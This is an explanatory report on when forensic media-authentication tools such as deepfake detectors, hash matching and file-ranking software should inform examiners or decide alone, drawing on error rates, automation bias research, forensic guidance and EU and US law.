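# Decision support and autonomous decisions in automated media authentication and forensics

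## What authentication tools report and who decides

Media authentication, a branch of digital forensics, establishes whether an image, video or sound recording is what someone presents it as. Police, courts and newsrooms all depend on it. Traditionally, trained forensic examiners did the work by studying the file and the scene it shows. Software now does part of the work, and some programs return a verdict of real or fake. Similar software proposes matches for fingerprints and faces. Whoever uses such a program has to settle what role its output will play in decisions. The program gives decision support if its output informs a person who makes the decision and answers for it. The decision is autonomous if the output takes effect without a person judging the item.

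In a hypothetical case, a woman sends the police a twenty-second MP4 video in which her neighbour threatens her in a car park. She says she filmed it on her phone the evening before, but the neighbour says it is fake.

### What each kind of tool returns

A forensic analysis tool displays traces in a file, such as compression or noise patterns, and leaves the verdict to the examiner. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared three free tools of this kind (FotoForensics, Forensically, and InVID & WeVerify) with three programs that do give a verdict. All six accept only single still images, so for the car-park video the examiner would first export frames. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic laboratories, recommends a lossless format for that step in its *Best Practices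 for Digital Video Authentication*, version 1.2.

Error level analysis resaves an image at a known compression setting and maps how much each region changes. A region with a different history from its surroundings may stand out. A noise map shows similar differences in the fine grain that a camera leaves across a picture. For the video, the examiner might get a dark image with a lighter patch around the neighbour's mouth, which could come from a pasted mouth or from compression alone. Rettinger and colleagues show that such maps can make genuine images look suspicious and fake ones look clean. On one genuine photograph, error level analysis and several compression tests highlighted the same regions because a strongly coloured foreground stood against a contrasting background. A wholly AI-generated face gave a nearly featureless map.

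Other forensic tools examine the file rather than the picture. They list the metadata (date, resolution, frame timing, sometimes the phone model and location) and the order of the file's internal components, which editing programs often rearrange. If the woman's file carries an editing program's tag, that program probably wrote the file, but the examiner still has to find out what it changed. SWGDE warns that people can alter metadata without affecting playback, and that someone could edit a video and put it back on the phone before handing the phone over. It recommends comparing the file with a new recording from the same phone, or at least the same model.

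A detector is a classifier trained on real and fake media. It returns a label and usually a score within seconds, and the user needs no forensic training. For a frame of the video, the whole output might be "fake, 87%". The makers of the three detectors that Rettinger and colleagues tested disclose neither the design nor the training data. DecopyAI and FaceOnLive give an estimated probability of manipulation, while Bitmind gives its confidence in whichever label it has chosen, so 95% beside the label "real" from Bitmind means almost the opposite of 95% from the other two. None of these scores is the probability that the neighbour is right, which also depends on the detector's measured accuracy and on how common fakes are among the items it receives.

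A provenance record is a signed history that accompanies a file. Its specification is *Content Credentials*, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A camera or editing program attaches statements about the file and signs them cryptographically, creating a bundle called a manifest. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends a new manifest at each significant event, such as creation or export from an editor, and as few as possible otherwise, because signing takes significant resources. For the video, a record might show that a certain make of phone signed the file at 21:14 and that the file still matches what the phone signed. Whether to trust that record depends on who signed it. If there is no record, the police learn little, since many devices never write one. Forensic Focus' *Deepfake Forensics*, which sets out a workflow from the forensic software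 vendor Amped Software, likewise says that missing metadata does not prove manipulation.

### Generated, edited, or not what the sender says it is

When the neighbour calls the video fake, he may mean that a generative model produced some or all of it, or that somebody edited a real recording, for instance by cutting the sentence before the threat. He may also mean that the recording is real and unedited but is two years old or shows the two of them rehearsing a play. These are separate questions, and evidence on one may not settle the others.

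Generation and editing leave different traces. When someone copies, splices or removes part of a photograph, the altered region has a different origin from the rest, and noise, compression or lighting may not match at the boundary. A generative model can synthesise the entire picture with consistent noise and compression, which leaves no such boundary. A model can also be used for editing, for example to replace only a face in an otherwise real recording. Forensic Focus warns that an examiner who asks only whether the whole image is real or fake can miss such local changes.

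Editing does not imply deception. People crop and brighten pictures, and messaging services compress them. When Rettinger and colleagues tested the forensic analysis tools, they included edited photographs and counted "real" as the correct answer for them. A laboratory that needs to know whether anyone has altered a file would want those photographs classified differently. Users therefore need to find out what a tool's developers or testers counted as "real" before relying on that label.

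Checking whether a recording is what its sender says it is mostly requires evidence from outside the file. SWGDE's video guidance says that its methods cannot determine whether the events in a recording are authentic, because a camera original may show a scripted scene. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication*, version 2.0, defines staging as physical changes to a scene before someone records it, and notes that detecting them may take help from scene investigators or comparison with other pictures of the place. The same guidance separates integrity from truth. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, can verify that the laboratory's copy is identical to the file it was copied from, but not that the events shown were genuine. A detector can identify at most generation and editing, so even a perfect one would return "real" for an unedited recording of a staged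 scene.

### Who acts on the result

The investigator is likely to see the tool's output first and must then decide what to do next. If the investigator closes the complaint because the tool reported "fake, 87%", nobody collects the phone and the original recording may disappear. An investigator who treats the result as a lead has reason to collect the phone quickly and ask who else was in the car park. Forensic Focus and Rettinger and colleagues both favour treating the result as a lead. Rettinger and colleagues advise practitioners to handle tool outputs as intelligence, one input among several that need corroboration.

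The examiner has a narrower task and more time. Under SWGDE's video guidance, the examiner starts by reviewing the request, including what camera supposedly made the file, when, who has held it since, and whether the question extends to the date or the events shown. The examiner then runs every applicable test and does not rely on any single one. The examiner may conclude that the file is consistent with an original, that it is inconsistent with one, or that the result is inconclusive. A second person with comparable training independently reviews that opinion.

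A worked example in SWGDE's image guidance shows why analysts run several tests rather than relying on metadata alone. Police download images of suspected child exploitation and ask a laboratory whether the child is real and whether anyone has manipulated the pictures. The analyst finds nothing amiss in the metadata, where the creation and modification dates agree and there is no tag from image-processing software. However, one portion of one image shows 8×8 JPEG compression blocks that are absent elsewhere, and its lighting, scale and depth of field do not match the rest. The analyst concludes that this image appears to have been manipulated.

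If the neighbour's case goes further, a prosecutor decides whether to charge him, a judge decides whether the jury may see the video and hear the examiner, and the jury decides how much weight to give them. Each of these people usually sees less of the underlying material than the examiner did. For example, a juror who hears only that software rated the video 87% likely to be fake does not know, as the examiner does, how faint the patch around the mouth was, and has no way to check.

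### From support to autonomy

Decision support and autonomous decisions are the ends of a scale. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels, adapted from a 1978 list. The right-hand column below applies them to the woman's complaint, using illustrative examples that do not describe any police system.

| Level | What the computer does | Applied to the complaint |
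|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The examiner studies the file unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Software lists every known cause of a trace |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software leaves two causes, recompression and splicing |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A detector returns "fake" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | The complaint closes when an officer clicks "approve" |
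| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The complaint closes after 48 hours unless an officer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The complaint closes and an officer gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | An officer learns of the closure only by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | The system selects which closures produce a notice |
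| 10 | Decides and acts alone | No officer sees the complaint |

Up to level 5, the output takes effect only after a person agrees, and from level 7 it takes effect automatically. Level 6 is awkward because the output takes effect if an officer doesn't veto it within 48 hours, whether the officer weighed the video carefully or never opened it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens apply a scale of automation separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A single overall scale can suggest that every increase in automation reduces human control. A program that computes a noise map automates nearly all of one part of the analysis and none of the selection, while a detector also proposes the decision. Police could connect either program to a case system that acts on its own or to one that waits for an officer, though laws on human oversight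 may limit that choice.

### Errors and reliance

Suppose a laboratory runs a detector on 100 fake videos and 100 genuine ones. If the detector labels 80 of the fakes as fake, its recall is 80%. If it labels 90 of the genuine videos as genuine, its specificity is 90%. Rettinger and colleagues report specificity, which they call the "real detection rate", because rejecting authentic evidence can do serious harm. In the car-park case, a missed fake hurts the neighbour, while a genuine video labelled as fake hurts the woman.

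Across the 200 videos, the detector is right 170 times and wrong 30 times. A reviewer is anyone who checks an output before someone acts on it. Suppose a reviewer accepts 12 of the 30 wrong outputs (over-reliance, at a rate of 40%) and overrules 17 of the 170 correct ones (under-reliance, at a rate of 10%). The reviewer has then corrected 18 errors and introduced 17, so the pair is right 171 times, one more than the detector alone. Because correct outputs are so much more numerous than wrong ones, a modest rate of under-reliance can cancel much of the benefit of checking.

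Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Later literature aims at what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A simple measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which records the person's judgement before the advice appears and counts only cases in which the person switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The simple measure would also count a reviewer who had already judged a genuine video fake before the detector returned "fake", although that agreement is no evidence of reliance.

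Automation bias is a tendency and one cause of over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and says its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the detector returns "real", and the examiner never notices that the shadows in the car park point in different directions. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong output. For instance, the detector returns "fake", and the investigator closes the complaint although the original is on the woman's phone.

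The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and the task was medical, so the figures do not apply to a forensic laboratory, but they are evidence against assuming that expertise is enough protection.

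If a reviewer accepts every output, the result in the example of 200 videos is 170 correct decisions, the same as the detector's. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that as the share of accepted outputs approaches 100%, the joint accuracy of person and machine converges on the machine's accuracy. A reviewer who rejects some outputs can make joint accuracy higher or lower than the tool's. With a tool that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who accepts 66.7% of its outputs, joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which outputs the person rejects. For a two-way label, if *a* is the tool's accuracy and *r* the share of outputs accepted, joint accuracy lies between |*a* + *r* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *r*|, and both bounds equal *a* when *r* is 1. A reviewer who accepts 95% of outputs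 can therefore raise or lower accuracy by at most five percentage points.

A support tool can become autonomous without any change to the software. An officer who approves every closure at level 5 has in effect moved the system to level 7, because the tool's output determines the outcome even though the officer's name is on the form. A high acceptance rate does not prove that this has happened, since a careful reviewer with a very good detector would also agree nearly every time. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the reviewer thought of the video before seeing the label.

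## Deciding what the tool may settle on its own

A police force or laboratory that uses an authentication tool has to decide which outputs may take effect without a person judging the item. It should decide separately for each use, because the same output can lead to very different actions. If a detector returns "fake" for the car-park video, the force might move the complaint down a queue or close it, and only closing it ends the inquiry. The force or laboratory should therefore first write down what happens if nobody intervenes, then apply six tests to that action.

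### Six tests

The decision starts with the tool's error rates on material like the items it will receive. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021), a roadmap for fingerprint work and similar fields, recommends that laboratories test an algorithm on samples of known origin that match casework in type, quality and condition and are separate from its training samples. For the car-park complaint, the test samples would be phone videos, some of them recompressed by messaging services. Small tests reveal little about rare errors. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would make no mistakes on 300 test files about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score does not rule out that rate. Many laboratories may lack even a test of that size. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* notes that practitioners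 trust their methods and tools but often struggle to justify that trust scientifically.

The next factor is the harm each kind of error could cause, such as putting the neighbour on trial or leaving the woman without protection. The force can allow a tool to take one action but not another. For example, it might let the tool send a video it labels "fake" straight to an examiner, where a mistake takes up some of the examiner's time, but not let it close a complaint based on the same label.

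Whether the force can undo the act depends on what evidence is lost before anyone notices the mistake. An officer can reopen a closed complaint in a minute, but by then the woman may have replaced her phone and the car park's cameras may have recorded over their footage. The force can sometimes make an act easier to reverse, for example by copying the phone before any closure takes effect.

Volume is the usual reason for wanting automation, but at high volume even a small error rate produces many errors. A 1% error rate across 200,000 files means 2,000 errors. Human checking can add to the errors, however, when the tool is very accurate. The reviewer in the earlier example accepted 40% of wrong outputs and overruled 10% of correct ones. If that reviewer checked 1,000 outputs from a tool that is right 99% of the time, they would correct 6 of its 10 errors and introduce 99 new ones. A real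 reviewer would probably overrule such a tool less often, but checking would reduce the number of errors only if they overruled fewer than about 0.6% of its correct outputs. Some high-volume, low-error tasks are therefore better left to the software, provided they also pass the other tests.

The tool should also abstain when an item falls outside its tested range. A detector trained on well-lit faces may still return a label for a dark video of a man facing away from the camera. If the tool cannot abstain, the laboratory has to screen items by file type, resolution or subject before running it. Swofford and Champod want written protocols to state what may go into an algorithm, which would guide this screening.

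Finally, the affected person must be able to contest the result. The woman would need to know that software closed her complaint, see what it returned and reach someone with authority to reopen the case. This also protects the force, because if nobody reviews the tool's outputs, a challenge from the person affected may be the only way the force learns of a mistake.

A high volume of items is a reason to automate, but the other five tests set the conditions for doing so. If nobody has measured the tool's errors on similar material, or if a mistake would do serious, irreversible harm, a person should judge the item however long the backlog is.

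### Swofford and Champod's six levels

Forensic examiners can let software settle a question, keep software out of it, or choose something in between. Swofford and Champod set out six levels of algorithm use, modelled on the car industry's levels of autonomous driving. Their levels concern when the examiner sees the algorithm's output, how the laboratory resolves a disagreement, and how far the reported conclusion depends on the output, whereas the ten-level scale in the previous section concerns who acts on an output. All six levels assume that the laboratory has already validated the algorithm.

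| Level | When the examiner sees the output | What settles a disagreement | Basis of the reported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | Never | Does not arise | Examiner's opinion |
| 1. Algorithm assistance | After forming an opinion, if the examiner wishes | Examiner's discretion | Examiner's opinion |
| 2. Algorithm quality control | After forming an opinion, always | Written procedure | Examiner's opinion, with the algorithm's support |
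| 3. Algorithm-informed evaluation | Before forming an opinion, always | Written procedure | Algorithm's output, with the examiner's support |
| 4. Algorithm-dominated evaluation | Examiner forms no opinion and oversees the process | Written procedure | Algorithm's output |
| 5. Algorithm only | No examiner takes part | Does not arise | Algorithm's output |

At Level 0, the examiner evaluates the car-park video without an algorithm. Swofford and Champod place most forensic disciplines except DNA at this level. Examiners are comfortable with this way of working, but critics object that no statistics support the conclusions.

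At Level 1, the examiner reaches an opinion and may then run a detector. If the examiner thinks the video is consistent with an original and the detector returns "fake", the examiner can ask a colleague for a second opinion or proceed anyway. This lets examiners get used to the software at little risk, but nothing prevents them from wrongly dismissing an output that contradicts them. Because the output is not part of the reported conclusion, a reader of the report might never learn of the disagreement.

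Level 2 makes the check compulsory. The laboratory sets a criterion in advance, such as a minimum score, and a written procedure sets out what happens if the output does not support the examiner's opinion. This gives the conclusion empirical support without changing how examiners form opinions, but they cannot use the output while weighing the evidence. Swofford and Champod present this as a limitation, but if examiners write down their opinions before running the software, the laboratory also gains the record of prior judgement that an audit needs.

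At Level 3, the examiner sees the output first and takes it into account. Swofford and Champod name one limitation, which is that the interpretation still depends on subjective judgement. Automation bias may be another, because an examiner who has already read "fake" may look for signs of fakery. Swofford and Champod also describe this level somewhat inconsistently. In their table, the algorithm's output is the basis for the conclusion, while in their text it is one of many factors in the examiner's opinion. A laboratory that adopts Level 3 should decide which it means, since the two could lead to different reports when the examiner's opinion differs from the software's output.

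At Level 4, the examiner gives no opinion on the video and checks only that the tool suits the video and that staff used the tool correctly. Results vary less between examiners, but courts may be wary of software whose workings nobody can explain. Under this report's definitions, Level 4 already counts as an autonomous decision because no person judges the item.

Level 5 removes the oversight too. Swofford and Champod reserve it for highly accurate algorithms in high-throughput work where the people concerned have understood and accepted the risks. They doubt courts would accept such results as substantive evidence, with no expert to testify about the process. The question is still open in the United States, where the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) gives judges an overview of machine-generated forensic conclusions but is not meant to resolve the legal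 disputes about them.

Swofford and Champod advise laboratories to choose a target level, start with a short pilot at Level 1 and move up one level at a time. For fingerprints, they suggest Level 2 or 3. They consider Level 4 possible but premature because the available algorithms do not capture every feature examiners use. They would limit Level 5 to good-quality samples, such as two complete sets of recorded prints.

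This advice depends partly on what examiners and courts will tolerate. Swofford and Champod write that, from a purely scientific point of view, practitioners should move swiftly to the higher levels. They cite a review of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues, in which statistical methods matched or beat human judgement across fields such as medical diagnosis and parole, and were about 10% more accurate on average. That finding may not carry over to deepfake detectors, because people who make fakes can change their methods in response to detection, a problem that doesn't arise when predicting academic success. This makes the case for staying at the lower levels stronger for detectors than the one Swofford and Champod make for fingerprints.

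They also list seven things that a laboratory needs before it uses any algorithm in casework:

- education in probability and reasoning, for lawyers and judges as well as examiners
- training on the particular algorithm, including the conditions under which developers tested it
- written protocols, open to the public, for inputs, interpretation, reporting and conflicts
- validation of the algorithm's design, its code and its error rates
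- verification that it performs as expected with the laboratory's own staff and procedures
- a competency test for each user before that person handles a case
- monitoring through proficiency tests, audits and fresh checks after software or hardware changes

The last requirement matters especially for a detector that runs on its vendor's servers, because the vendor can replace the model at any time, and earlier validation results may not apply to the new one.

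### Matching files to known illegal images

Hash matching is the strongest candidate for autonomy among the three uses considered here. Child-protection bodies and technology companies keep lists of hashes computed from images that someone has viewed and classed as child sexual abuse material. Software computes the hash of each file found on a seized computer or uploaded by a customer and checks whether it is on the list.

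Accidental matches are not a practical concern with a modern cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a widely used standard, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. If police compare ten million seized files with a list of ten million hashes, the chance that any two different files match by accident is below one in 10⁶³. The remaining errors come from people, who may have misclassified the original image or may apply one country's list in another where the legal definition differs. A match also does not settle whether the image is authentic, since even a composite can have perfect file integrity, as the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* points out.

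Changing a single bit changes a cryptographic hash completely, so many services also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The operator chooses how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Perceptual matches therefore need measured error rates, unlike exact matches.

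Hash matching does well on the remaining tests. The software automatically abstains on a file that is not on the list. It returns no match, and the examiner learns only that nobody has listed the file. A defence expert can recompute an exact hash and contest the result. A laboratory can reasonably let an exact match assign a file to a category, which also spares examiners from viewing the image again. It has less reason to let the match decide whether to charge the owner, since the match does not show who put the file on the computer or whether that person knew it was there.

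US appeals courts have considered the narrower question of whether police may open a matched file without a warrant when no one at the company has viewed it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. Under the private search doctrine, police may generally repeat a search that a private party has carried out, but may not go beyond it.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of Wilson's email attachments to images that Google staff had earlier classed as child sexual abuse material. Google reported the attachments without anyone there opening them, and an agent then opened all four without a warrant. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the agent had gone beyond Google's search, because the agent learned more by looking at the images than Google's label conveyed. The court considered the reliability of the matching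 technology relevant to whether police could obtain a warrant, not to whether they needed one.

The Second Circuit agreed that the police needed a warrant in *United States v. Maher* (2024), another case that began with a Google match. But it let the prosecution use the evidence because the police had relied in good faith on the law as it then appeared. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) had already ruled for the government in similar cases. The *Miller* court reasoned that a sufficiently reliable match made it virtually certain what the detective would see on opening the file.

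The disagreement between the courts affects how a force sets up its system. Where *Wilson* or *Maher* applies, a match may automatically generate a report and support a warrant application, but an officer should not open the file until a judge has approved the search. However accurate the tool is, some acts that could follow from its output also need legal authority.

### Sorting a large seizure

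Suppose police seize computers holding 200,000 images and videos, and examiners have time to view 5,000. Software can rank the files by how likely they are to matter, so examiners see the most promising ones first. Nobody needs to approve each file's position in the ranking, and doing so would take longer than viewing the files.

If the examiners review every file, the ranking affects only the order. Swofford and Champod allow fingerprint database searches even at Level 0 for a similar reason, because the examiner still evaluates the prints. But if the examiners stop after 5,000 files, the ranking in effect excludes the other 195,000 from review. The harm depends on what those files contain. A program designed to find incriminating material may rank a file that helps the suspect near the bottom, and neither side will know that it exists.

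Viewing a random sample of the unseen files gives some protection. If examiners view 300 of them and find nothing relevant, they can be about 95% confident, by the same calculation as in the first test, that no more than 1% of the remainder is relevant. That may be good enough for some purposes, but 1% of 195,000 is still 1,950 files. A larger sample reduces the limit roughly in proportion, so 3,000 files with nothing relevant would lower it to about 0.1%.

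The sorting is easy to undo as long as the police keep all the files. An examiner can rank them again with other software or search for a name that comes up later. The defence can contest the result if it learns how the police ranked the files and where they stopped. Under these conditions, the software can set the order by itself. A person should decide when to stop looking, and should record the reason. Deleting the low-ranked files, or returning the computers without keeping a copy, would have to pass its own tests.

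### A program that issues the conclusion

Magnet Verify, from the forensic software company Magnet Forensics, examines a media file's structure and metadata. According to the company's *Media Forensics* page, it compares structural signatures with a library of more than 130,000 references. According to the company's *Making media authentication easier to understand with automated analysis*, the program produces over 50 data points about a file, and a newer function turns them into a plain-language conclusion. In the company's example, the program reports strong support that a file is not a camera original and support that the video editor CapCut last encoded it.

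In the car-park complaint, such a conclusion would not establish what the edit had changed. The woman may have used CapCut only to trim ten seconds of silence from the beginning, or somebody may have used it to cut the sentence before the threat.

*Evaluating the use of a novel expert system*, a summary by Magnet Forensics, reports that the company's expert system did 22% better than a human at interpreting complex authentication results. The summary refers to a paper by Magnet's own team in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* but doesn't describe the study's design or comparison group. A laboratory should therefore check the paper for the number of files, the training of the people who interpreted them and the standard for a correct answer.

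Each of these details could change what the figure means. If the humans were right 70% of the time, an improvement of 22 percentage points would bring the system to 92%, whereas a relative improvement of 22% would bring it to about 85%, with nearly twice as many errors. The comparison group matters even more. Better results than investigators with no training in file structure would justify giving the system to investigators, but using it in place of experienced examiners would require a comparison with those examiners.

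The people behind the research also have an interest in the product. The 2026 conference programme of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) lists a talk by Brandon Epstein and Bertram Lyons with nearly the same title as the paper. Epstein presents a webinar series for Magnet. Lyons, interviewed in Kellogg Insight's *In a World of Widespread Video Sharing, What's Real and What's Not?*, called a video authentication product "our tool". Developers often publish the first test of their own software, and their interest does not make the result wrong, but a laboratory would want an independent test on its own kind of casework before relying on the number.

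The program's conclusions are easier to contest than a detector's bare score, because users can trace each one through the decision tree to the tests behind it. Magnet says the program is also repeatable, meaning the same file gives the same result whoever runs it, but it could still make the same mistake every time. A laboratory could test how well the program identifies cases it cannot settle by submitting recordings from phones and apps missing from the reference library.

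Magnet says forensic examiners will always be essential, but it also promotes automated analysis to investigators and prosecutors who lack deep technical expertise. If an examiner records an opinion and then runs the program, that fits Level 2. If an investigator reads the program's conclusion and acts on it, that is close to Level 5, even though a person read the result, because nobody has evaluated the file and nobody qualified has checked that the program suits it. Given the evidence on Magnet's own pages, the program can reasonably supply leads or check an examiner's opinion, but it should not settle authenticity by itself.

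### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk. Annex III, point 6, includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting crimes. A detector that police run on the car-park video would appear to fall under this point, though the same detector in a newsroom would not.

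The other uses are less clear. Software that ranks seized files by relevance does not obviously evaluate their reliability, and Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Plain hash comparison probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, because the software follows fixed rules and infers nothing. Magnet's decision tree is harder to classify, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people but include systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, and an expert system has features of both.

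For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 explicitly names. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

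These provisions leave much of the practical problem to the user. A reviewer can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong label, and Article 14 sets no maximum rate of over-reliance. A police force could give its officers a training session and an override button, and still close every complaint that the detector labels "fake".

The duties have also not yet taken effect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They are now due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

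Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a data protection law from 2016, already applies through national legislation. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. Automatically closing the woman's complaint could well significantly affect her, but moving a file up an examiner's queue probably wouldn't have that effect on anyone.

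The word "solely" matters because a force whose officer clicks "approve" on every closure can argue that a human made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice read similar wording in the General Data Protection Regulation broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. It held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. A court could apply the same reasoning to a detector's score that an officer always follows. A force that wants to rely on human involvement should therefore be able to show that its officers examine the videos and sometimes reach a different conclusion from the detector.

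### How ready forensic practitioners are

In *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, MacDermott (2026) surveyed 59 people working in or around digital forensics and cybersecurity. When asked whether their employer had issued guidance or legislation on deepfakes, 71% said no, 14% said yes, and 15% were unsure. Only 22% felt confident they could detect a deepfake, while 36% did not and 42% were unsure.

Few respondents had handled many deepfake cases. Of the 49 who described their experience with such cases, 28 reported none. Even so, 90% of the full group considered deepfakes a growing problem for the field. Opinions of AI detection tools were mostly cautious. Of the 51 respondents who answered, 14 called the tools ineffective, 9 called them reasonably effective, and most of the others were in between or uncertain. Respondents complained of false results and said detectors were falling behind the programs that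 generate fakes.

The survey is weak evidence about police laboratories. Only 13 respondents worked in law enforcement or government and 4 as digital forensic consultants, while 17 were academics or lecturers. The percentages pool all respondents, so the 71% includes people at universities that may have no reason to issue forensic guidance. MacDermott recruited through conferences, social media and personal referrals, which probably favoured people with an interest in the subject. In addition, 78% of respondents were in the United Kingdom, where the EU rules do not apply. The survey's dates are also uncertain, because the paper places it between March and October 2024 but describes promoting it at events in 2025.

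Despite these limits, the answers point to a practical obstacle to using Swofford and Champod's scheme, which at Levels 2 to 4 depends on written procedures for resolving conflicts between examiner and algorithm. A unit without such procedures can let examiners consult a detector at their own discretion, but it has no agreed way to proceed when the detector's result contradicts theirs. MacDermott reports that many practitioners, lacking established frameworks, rely on trial and error, and recommends standard procedures for acquiring, validating and reporting on evidence and for deciding where detection tools fit into the work.

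## Working out what a detector's verdict is worth

If the police run the car-park video through a detector and it returns "fake", the weight of that label depends on the detector's recall and specificity. These rates change with the camera, the compression, the size of the picture and the program that made the fake, so the laboratory needs rates measured on recordings like the woman's.

### Testing on similar material

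Detectors can do much worse on phone footage than on research collections. *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 95 detectors with 200 people on DF40, a standard benchmark, and on a new set of mobile phone videos of everyday activities. On the phone videos, the detectors' accuracy fell to 53.7%, close to guessing, while the people reached 78.4%. The detectors tended to flag authentic videos as fake.

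A laboratory could build a closer test itself. Staff would act out arguments in car parks after dark, film them on several phones and send some of the files through messaging apps. They would then use programs anyone can get to fake some of the footage, replacing a face in some files and only the spoken words in others, because the neighbour has not said what kind of fake he suspects. The laboratory would count errors separately for each kind of fake, and for files before and after compression, since an average can hide a kind of fake that the detector never catches. It should also keep the files from the vendor, which might otherwise train its next model on them.

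### Six free tools on 250 images

Few laboratories have such a test, so most have to borrow figures from published ones. Rettinger and colleagues provide the most direct figures for tools that investigators can use for free. Two investigators with law enforcement experience ran the tests, using different images for the two kinds of tool.

The forensic analysis tools were tested on 100 images from research collections, 63 fake and 37 genuine. An investigator ran every analysis a tool offered and then chose a label. The detectors were tested on 150 other images, 90 fake and 60 genuine. This second set had 110 images of faces and 40 of whole scenes, including crimes. Before running any detector, one investigator labelled the same 150 images by eye, using only a zoom function and taking an average of 43 seconds each.

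| Tool | Kind | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic analysis | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| FotoForensics | Forensic analysis | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic analysis | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| FaceOnLive | Detector | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Bitmind | Detector | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| DecopyAI | Detector | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Investigator by eye | None | 0.94 | 0.93 |

With the forensic analysis tools, the investigator caught most fakes but also condemned many genuine pictures, including 23 of the 37 in the case of InVID & WeVerify. The detectors rarely condemned a genuine picture, but two of them missed about half the fakes. (The text of the paper puts InVID & WeVerify's recall at 83%, but only the table's 87% fits the accuracy beside it.)

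The detectors' recall varied widely with the program that had made the fake. The next table gives the number of fakes each one caught.

| Source of the fakes | Images | DecopyAI | FaceOnLive | Bitmind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 (invented faces) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| StarGAN2 (altered faces) | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Other generative adversarial networks | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| HeyGen (commercial avatars) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
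| SimSwap (swapped faces) | 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Diffusion models, faces | 20 | 9 | 17 | 14 |
| Diffusion models, scenes | 20 | 13 | 20 | 10 |

None of the three detectors caught any of the ten images from HeyGen, a consumer service that produces talking likenesses of people. Ten images is a small sample, and a detector that caught a quarter of HeyGen's output would still miss ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). Image size may also have contributed. FaceOnLive missed only one fake larger than 500 pixels on its longest side, so at least nine of the HeyGen images must have been 500 pixels or smaller. But FaceOnLive caught 28 of the 54 fakes in that size range, so size alone is unlikely to explain all ten misses.

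Rettinger and colleagues also compared each detector's labels with the investigator's. FaceOnLive agreed with the investigator on 77% of the images, Bitmind on 66% and DecopyAI on 64%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.54, 0.36 and 0.33 respectively. When the investigator and a detector agreed, their label was right 97% of the time for each of the three detectors. When they disagreed, the investigator was right in 83% to 89% of cases, mostly because the detector had missed a fake.

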